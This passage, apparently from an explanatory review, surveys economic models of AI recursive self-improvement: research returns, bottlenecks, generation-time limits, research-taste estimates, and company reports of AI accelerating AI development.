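| Researchers needed for steady growth after A doubles | 1.59 times as many | 2.52 times as many |
| AI researchers available after A doubles | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 84% | 119% |

Doubling the software's efficiency makes further improvements harder to find, but it also doubles the research staff. With β = 0.5, the extra staff more than make up for the extra difficulty, so growth speeds up. With β = 1, they don't fully make up for it, so growth slows down.

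Growth can still be fast when r is below 1, because companies also buy more computers. With β = 1 in the example, efficiency in the steady state grows three times as fast as computing power. But growth would then slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Estimates of r

According to later accounts, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that growth could become explosive if machines took over every task in production and research, though they stressed that bottlenecks might prevent this. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model of AI progress around computing power. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether better software could produce an explosion without any new chips. They put r between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes in the table.

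Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain r as the number of times output doubles when total research doubles. They list estimates of 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. They think there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that software progress would accelerate by itself once AI did the research, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

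More recent estimates of r are higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the models simplified.

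The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but not its initial speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. By Jones's equation with λ = 0.75, a thousandfold increase in staff would immediately make progress 178 times as fast. Even if r were below 1, a great deal could happen before that speed faded.

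### A network of research sectors

AI progress also depends on better chips and on money for research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) account for this by dividing research into sectors, with progress in each helping progress in the others.

Suppose that AI does the research on both software and chips, and that a 1 per cent improvement in either makes both kinds of research go 0.6 per cent faster, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If only one of them improves, the growth exponent is 0.6 and growth fades. If both improve by 1 per cent, both kinds of research go 1.2 per cent faster, so the exponent is 1.2 and the equations have a singularity.

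With more sectors, the modeller puts these effects in a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in one sector speeds up when another sector, or the same one, improves by 1 per cent. Growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a combination of improvements without changing their proportions. In the example, the matrix multiplies equal improvements in software and chips by 1.2, so 1.2 is an eigenvalue.

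The economy adds another feedback loop, since higher output can pay for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

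Six years is surprisingly short for an economy in which people still do most of the work outside software, but the six years begin only once AI does all the software research. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues think full automation within a few years is a serious possibility, but it had not happened when they wrote.

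The economic loop may be the more dependable of the two. In their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research might not transform growth by itself, whereas automating production almost certainly would, because machines can build more machines without new ideas. In their example, natural resources earn 5 per cent of all income. Full automation raises the share earned by machines and other capital from 33 per cent to 95 per cent, and output can then grow more than ten times as fast for the same rate of technological progress. But this loop starts more slowly, because it requires building factories and robots.

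### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to connect such models to data from AI companies. Because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things, they define narrower terms. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, even if companies still employ people. A "self-sustaining acceleration" happens when AI systems can speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a finite-time singularity, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. This is different from the process that Good described.

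They fault Good for treating an explosion as certain once machines can design better machines, since diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent it.

Their basic model separates efficiency from capability. Research makes training more efficient, efficient training produces more capable AI systems, and more capable systems speed up research. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Efficiency accelerates by itself if

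(effect of efficiency on its own improvement) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research) > 1

In Jones's equation, the effect of efficiency on its own improvement is 1 − β. If capability is the number of AI researchers, C × A, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 1 per cent and speeds up research by λ per cent. The condition is then 1 − β + λ > 1, the same as before.

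The more general version can describe an acceleration that stops. Suppose that training has two stages, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of the original, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 50.5%. Overall efficiency can never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think these are likely because AI will help with some parts of AI development much more than others.

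They also consider an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities only. AI systems might quickly get better at making algorithms efficient, where a computer can check the result, but improve much more slowly at the broader work that matters to the economy. Economic output might then hardly change, even with the feedback loop running at full strength.

To find out whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They assume that research effort and training efficiency have both been tripling each year, so a 1 per cent rise in effort eventually brings a 1 per cent rise in efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each added point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 per cent, which eventually raises efficiency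 by 15 per cent and adds about one more point.

There is little evidence on the actual effect. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, when Claude models had gained about 16 points over a version from February 2025. That is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, well below the 15 per cent threshold. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to be roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. Their rough conclusion is that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

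This conclusion depends on uncertain growth estimates. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one cited estimate has it, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore have been growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. Only the companies have the data to settle this.

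### Weak links and other bottlenecks

The main objection to forecasts of explosive growth is that machines may do almost everything very well but still have to wait for people to do the rest. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very fast while humans decide which matrix to invert.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts this in a model of the whole economy. It divides production into tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest one limits output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task can't replace another.

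If tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but the last 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. At that value, making a third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by less than a fifth, and doing the same for 95 per cent of it raises output only 3.6-fold. The table also shows how sensitive the results are to σ, especially when few tasks remain.

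They then let automation feed back on itself. New ideas make machines better, companies use machines for more tasks, output rises, and some of it pays for research into new ideas. If machines keep improving at their past pace in American business, economic growth rises to just 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income can become infinite, but not until around 2060. In both cases, growth explodes only once machines do every task.

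Historical data give some support to the idea of weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. But they estimated the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call "heroic". Their forecasts depend heavily on how much faster machines' productivity has grown than workers'. They put the difference at 3.6 percentage points a year or more, but it could be as little as 0.1 if automation was half as fast as they estimated.

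Some critics think Jones and Tonetti underestimate how quickly automation will come. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Dominic Coey's criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) matters more for modelling. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, all ideas go into a single stock that improves every task, so ideas about AI have no special role and AI can't specifically improve itself. Coey also expects companies to direct their research at the tasks holding them back, since improving those is most valuable. He concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

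Davidson, Halperin and colleagues built a model with separate sectors and found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation moves through the tasks quickly enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's result, since both models allow explosive growth once few enough tasks depend on people. They differ mainly in how soon that happens. Many of the tasks likely to hold back national output, such as rewiring a house or looking after a confused patient, play no part in writing better AI software. Software research could therefore accelerate for years while the economy as a whole barely sped up.

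But software research may have its own weak links. Researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, the available data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But small experiments already help predict some results at larger scales, and nobody knows how far such predictions can extend. High-quality data could also run short. AI systems can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers, but progress in fields such as biology may have to wait for physical experiments.

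A less obvious problem is that most improvements in training methods have helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training computing power times the smaller of computing power and algorithm quality. If computing power stays at 100, capability can never exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become. They also suggest an explanation that would make the pattern less of a problem. Companies were rapidly buying more computers, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale. If the supply of computers stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods.

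### A labour explosion

These objections all concern how much work AI systems can do, while Ord's concerns how good that work is. Ord argues that the models describe only a labour explosion, since more efficient software gives a company more AI researchers but not more able ones. Tadepalli likewise compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI workers.

Ord still accepts such models as something like a lower bound, but the bound is only as reliable as the model that produces it. Estimates of β come from periods when researchers of human ability still had plenty left to discover. If such researchers ran out of discoveries they could make, β would rise and the labour explosion would end sooner than the model predicts. More able researchers might be able to continue, but the equation does not include that possibility.

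Some economists try to count improvements in AI's ability. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill count any improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling efficiency would. They say including such improvements raises the estimate of r significantly. After also allowing for limited computing power, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

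Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as a separate part of the feedback loop, but they convert it into a number of workers when they estimate its effect. On the figures they cite, one more point on the capabilities index is equivalent to about 16 to 35 per cent more AI researchers. This is the effective-labour conversion again, and it works only for research that enough ordinary minds could do. The economists acknowledge that they poorly understand the returns to intelligence. They hope to avoid the problem by measuring how much faster research goes each time AI improves, whatever the reason.

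### How long each generation takes

Ord also criticizes the equation dA/dt = kA^p for omitting the delay before each improvement can help produce the next one. In practice, a company has to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute anything. A large training run can take three months or more.

The delay prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose that A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A². In continuous time, A becomes infinite after one year. Suppose instead that AI systems improve once a year, and that each time A rises by A². It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. This is faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date because it is the sum of a finite number of finite increases.

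A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive generations take. A has a finite-time singularity if and only if

1. the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
2. A grows without limit as the generations go on.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still not meet the condition on time. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. A thousand generations take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. There is no singularity even in Ord's example, where each of these generations multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth generation, in just over two years, it has 620 digits.

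In Ord's contrasting example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The times shrink very slightly faster than 1/n, and they sum to about 100.6 years. The gains also shrink, but their total has no limit, so A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years. A year earlier, A has risen by only about 460.

Whether a growth path has a singularity is a poor guide to how dramatic the growth will be. In these examples, almost anyone would call the path without a singularity more explosive. The slower path, which has a singularity, would also need generations shorter than the time light takes to cross an atom by the time it was halfway there. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and expects faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity to be the usual case.

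The minimum time differs for each kind of improvement. Ord suggests seconds for rewriting the instructions and tools around a fixed AI system, months for designing a better training run, and decades for replacing today's methods of making chips. The quick improvements affect only a small part of the whole, so he expects their gains to run out soon unless the slower improvements continue. Developers could reduce the months needed for a better training run by making training more efficient, or by improving an existing system instead of training a new one from scratch, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much either method can help.

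Suppose that each generation doubles A, and that the time for a generation falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, but can't fall below one month. If the time could keep halving, A would become infinite after two years. With the one-month minimum, growth becomes exponential, with A doubling every month, or rising about 4,000-fold a year. Ord expects growth in a real explosion to speed up, then stay at a high steady rate, and finally slow as A approaches some maximum.

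The continuous models can still be useful until the delays matter. With λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 and initial growth of 50 per cent a year, A rises about 670-fold in about 6.4 years, and by then it takes only three months to double. If a new generation also takes three months, each one from then on would have to more than double A to match the equation. The singularity would not happen in year 8, when the equation predicts it, but the predicted growth by a factor of several hundred could still be about right.

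Ord also warns against taking comfort from the lack of a singularity. If AI researchers made progress ten times as fast as humans, without further acceleration, they would still achieve a decade's worth of human progress every year.

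## Models in which AI becomes more capable than human researchers

By late 2026 several groups had tried to model the quality of AI research as well as its quantity. Tadepalli models which research tasks AI systems can do at all. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how well AI systems choose experiments, and allows them to become better at this than any person. Forethought, a research organisation, represents better AI researchers as a larger number of ordinary ones.

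### More tasks or cheaper work

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into many essential tasks, so that extra work on one only partly makes up for missing work on another. In this model, "capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. "Efficiency" is how much work one unit of computing power does on the tasks that AI has taken over.

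The number of human researchers, L, and the computing power for running AI researchers both stay fixed. Technology, A, follows Jones's equation, with total research output, R, in place of the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Better technology improves both capability and efficiency. When A rises by 1 per cent, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent, and efficiency rises by η per cent. Progress keeps accelerating only if two ratios are both above 1:

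r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The first is the return on efficiency, and the second is the return on capability. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and it is below 1.

AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do both matter. If AI became infinitely efficient but people still had to do a share h of the tasks, research output couldn't exceed L/h^(1/(1−σ)), even if every researcher moved to those tasks. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, that limit is about 6 times what the human staff could produce alone if h is a half, and about 370 times if h is a tenth. So for output to keep growing, h has to keep shrinking. If AI instead learned to do nearly every task but got no more efficient, the same computers would have to cover more tasks, and total output couldn't exceed that of the human staff plus a fixed number of AI researchers.

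In this model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but growth can still explode if that share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli can therefore test the conditions for explosive growth against current trends without waiting for full automation.

The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these figures, 0.92 by 0.86, gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

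Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, and assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. If the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work, which Tadepalli puts at about 60 per cent. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to bigger computers. These estimates give a return on capability of 3.45.

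All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a firmer result. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else together. Three of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines put that rate between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth is only about 9 per cent a year, because it excludes improvements that help mainly at large scale.

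The high return on capability depends on only a few long tasks. Tadepalli fitted the pattern to 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing. Only 15 of them took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. But halving the estimated growth of the horizon would still leave the return at about 1.7.

In this model, capability reaches its maximum when AI can do everything that people can do, so no machine has to be smarter than a person. An AI system that becomes better than the best human at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient at that task, so one brilliant choice is worth some number of adequate ones. The problem with the students and Radford now arises within a single task, where Tadepalli considers it easier to accept. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman "research taste", which other forecasters consider the most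 important kind.

### Milestones and extra workers

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a forecast of how fast AI would improve once it could do all the coding at an AI company. The project later described its method in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The forecasters listed milestones from a superhuman coder through a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. For each gap, they estimated how long human researchers would take to cross it without AI and how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if people would need ten years and AI makes research 20 times as fast, crossing the gap takes six months.

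This forecast includes machines smarter than any human, and they speed up the building of their successors. But the forecasters chose the milestones, so a more capable machine reaches the next one sooner without changing what it is. The estimates also assume that human researchers could eventually build every machine on the list by themselves. The forecasters are therefore again converting the work into human working time, even for machines that people might never work out how to build.

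The definition of a superhuman researcher also mixed ability with numbers. The term meant an AI system as productive as a company's best human researchers would be if there were 30 times as many of them and each worked 30 times as fast.

A single number, r, determined whether progress would accelerate. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if r is above 1. The forecasters set r at 2.77 for one part of the process and 1.56 for another. They called their method crude because they worked backwards from their guess about how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher.

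The estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They began with efficiency trends, then raised the estimate to allow for systems that perform better with the same computing power. To combine the two, they expressed every gain as an increase in the number of workers.

Their model therefore has no separate variable for an agent smarter than any human. Such an agent enters as extra workers, who affect the next system only through their number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of count. It describes a scenario in which AI matches the best human researchers and starts with an "effective population" of perhaps 100,000 experts, after which total research ability keeps rising by many orders of magnitude. This makes it easy to compare AI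 with the present research workforce, but it can't distinguish having more researchers from having more capable ones.

### Research taste beyond the best humans

The AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* forecast in December 2025 with a model built around research taste, or skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The project considers taste a more natural unit than parallel workers, and expects improvements in taste to drive any explosion from software alone.

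Let S be the efficiency of AI software, T the taste of the researchers, and X the rate at which they can run experiments. The model's central equation is

dS/dt = k S^(1−β) T X

so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments. AI systems gain taste as they gain "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train them multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

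T = constant × (effective compute)^m

If the supply of computers and the rate of experiments stay fixed, effective compute rises only through S. T is then proportional to S^m, which gives

dS/dt = constant × S^(1+m−β)

The growth exponent is above 1 when m is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity". With its central estimates of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, the exponent is 0.93, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. Under forecaster Eli Lifland's parameters, 38 per cent of simulations have a singularity, though this test ignores the upper limit on taste that the full model includes. Many of the other simulations still reach superintelligence through growth in computing power, but more slowly.

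The estimate of m is based partly on differences between people. The project assumes that a researcher better than 99.9 per cent of colleagues gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one. That researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The rest of the estimate is based on how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on past measures.

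The model extends the same curve beyond the human range. In the model, a "superintelligent AI researcher" is one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median. That is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, where the curve gives a taste of 3.7³, or about 51. In a normal distribution, only about one researcher in 10²⁰ would be that good, so the project asks its readers to imagine drawing researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths.

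Nobody knows whether such a researcher would have ideas 51 times as valuable, or only five times. The project collected a dozen survey responses about human researchers, which suggested that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the range as below it. That supports the curve up to the best humans, but everything above them is extrapolation. The result also depends heavily on the estimate for human researchers. If top researchers get only 1.85 times as much from an experiment as median ones, the estimate of the superintelligent researcher's taste falls from 51 to about 6.

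This model includes both things that Yudkowsky found missing. Its AI researchers can have more taste than any human, and that extra taste speeds up the research that gives the next system still more. The growth exponent also depends on how much taste each improvement brings, which is a version of his returns on cognitive reinvestment.

But taste is still interchangeable with the number of experiments. In the equation, a median researcher with 51 times as many experiments would make progress as fast as the superintelligent one. The model also averages taste over a company's researchers, although one exceptional person can set the direction for everyone else.

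An online comment, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, describes something closer to Good's idea. It suggests that a researcher with enough taste might be able to work out the next design from the results of old experiments, without running new ones. If each doubling of taste then came sooner than the last, there would be a singularity in taste. The project's equation can't represent a researcher who needs no experiments, because progress is zero whenever X is zero, however high T is.

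These models describe ability in different units, but for each model one can calculate how the doubling time of research speed changes in the long run if the supply of computers is fixed.

| Model | Number that covers superhuman ability | Where the number comes from | Length of each doubling compared with the last | The same, with the number halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Return on efficiency, 1.07 | Growth of efficiency and of research staff | 96% | 183% |
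| *AI 2027* | r, from 1.56 to 2.77 | Guess about how long people would need to build a superhuman researcher | 64% to 78% | 82% to 122% |
| Forethought | r, 1.2 | Efficiency trends, adjusted for better performance and limited computing | 89% | 159% |
| AI Futures Project | m, 0.248 | Differences between human researchers, and AI's past pace through the human range | 121% | 291% |

Halving the number turns acceleration into slowdown in Tadepalli's and Forethought's models and at the lower end of the *AI 2027* range. A factor of two is a small error for quantities like these, given that Forethought's range for r spans a factor of nine.

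### A test of research taste

Until 2026, forecasters mostly chose their values for research taste by judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of research taste directly. They gave AI systems eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist manipulation. The system under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

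They also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same job with the same coding system. Each attempt could use one processor for up to 40 hours. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and an AI system reached it in 20, the system's taste was 2.

The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Scores are relative to the best of a few experts on each problem, and these experts were probably not the best in the world. Since December 2025 the taste of leading systems had doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

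This is close to a comparison missing from the historical record, in which researchers of clearly different ability work on the same problems. But the trend depends heavily on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, regardless of speed. On that measure, the systems' performance had doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI systems were rapidly getting faster at reaching results that experts could also reach, while their best results improved much more slowly. The quality of the final results matters more for Good's argument, because it is where an ability that no amount of ordinary work can replace would show up.

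Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI system compare 540 of the AI systems' final submissions with the published literature. It found none with a structurally new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it seems. About 72 per cent of the human submissions combined known methods, 20 per cent followed a known recipe, and 8 per cent changed a known method. A problem that can be finished with 40 hours of computing may not require new ideas.

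People and machines still worked differently. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the AI Futures Model, taste in the model doubled about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the test, it had recently doubled every 4.6 points. Putting the measured rate into the model raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 per cent and brings the median date of superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028.

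Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent rate will continue and also applies to parts of taste they did not measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving. Their problems were small and had clear scores, unlike much research at AI companies. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the taste of the two systems they tested fell by roughly half.

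They also applied their measurement to the test for self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues proposed. The test requires each extra point on the index to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, and the evidence suggested only 9 per cent, but that figure left out the benefit of better-chosen experiments. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, experiments become about 15 per cent more productive per point. That could make up the difference if AI directed all the experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions about the value of better researchers. If experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget, progress would not be self-sustaining under any of the assumptions they considered.

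### Reports from AI companies

Other evidence shows how much AI is already speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

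Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The estimate also depends on which developers' models are included. Progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before when METR measured only Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

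The AI Futures Project took the finding very seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive forecast, and they could not work out why their model had been wrong. They now expect an AI system that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

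Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls this the naive extrapolation. In Tadepalli's model, m, β and the two returns determine whether the acceleration compounds. A doubling of speed can't show whether it will, because extra AI labour speeds up research at first whether or not the acceleration compounds.

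Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. These findings are mainly relevant to σ, which determines how much the remaining human work limits overall progress. If AI took over half of all research tasks and did them infinitely well, research could go up to six times as fast under Tadepalli's formula with σ at 0.61, but only twice as fast with σ at zero.

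Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of one of its new models to more computing power and organisational investment. This explanation is relevant to another of Tadepalli's inputs, the share of progress that comes from software. But in an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The company may have changed its practice between the two statements, or he may have used the term loosely. He gave no figure, so nobody can use the remark in a model.

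On 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. This raises the return on capability in Tadepalli's calculation from 3.45 to about 4.1, if everything else stays the same. The conclusion hardly changes, because efficiency was already the tighter constraint. The best public models had also reached a horizon of up to 27 hours, longer than any task in Tadepalli's sample.

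The AI Futures Model depended far more on the horizon, which it used to forecast when AI would do all of a company's coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the model because one parameter, which controls whether the horizon grows super-exponentially, could move that date from 2028 to 2049. The model's forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, came to agree that the method was weak. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admitted that it was unclear which horizon, if any, corresponded to full automation of coding. It added two other guides, the speed-up programmers get from AI and AI companies' revenue.

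Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. In November 2026, it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These weaknesses concern parts of taste that Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure. If those parts improve more slowly than the ability to choose experiments, m is lower than their test suggests.

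### What measurements over a limited range can show

Better data on current practice would not settle every parameter, because records of what companies did rarely show what they would have done with different resources. Tadepalli cites a study of whether research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, in which the same historical data support opposite answers. If computing means everything a company spends on research, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so labour substitutes easily. If it means experiments as large as the biggest training runs, the estimate is about zero, and no amount of labour can help.

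In an essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill argued for collecting experimental evidence. For example, a company could randomly give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. This would separate the effects of computing power and the number of researchers, which have grown together in the past. The company could isolate the effect of ability in the same way, by giving teams AI assistants of different quality.

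Experiments can show what happens over the range they cover. Whether growth becomes infinite is a different matter, because the conditions in Ord's theorem are about what happens over infinitely many generations. Measurements over a limited range therefore can't show by themselves whether growth will explode. Take two possible equations:

dA/dt = 0.5 A^1.25

dA/dt = 0.5 A^1.25 × (1 − A/1,000,000)

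If A starts at 1, the growth rates in the two equations differ by no more than 0.1 per cent until A reaches 1,000, which takes about 6.6 years. No realistic measurement could tell the equations apart during that time. A then becomes infinite at year 8 in the first equation but levels off at a million in the second.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose that

dA/dt = 0.5 A^0.75 + 0.000001 A²

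For about 17 years, until A reaches 100, the last term contributes less than 0.1 per cent of the growth, and the percentage growth rate falls steadily. Later that term dominates, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Something similar could happen if AI took over the last research tasks that had been holding back the rest. A measured return below 1 would have been correct at the time but misleading about future growth.

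Measuring AI capabilities may also get harder just as it starts to matter more. Kokotajlo warned in December 2025 that it costs METR exponentially more to build longer tasks and time people doing them. He wrote that if METR had to stop, forecasters might not be able to tell whether time horizons were "shooting up towards infinity" or still growing at a steady exponential rate. No one could be timed on tasks that require abilities above the human range.
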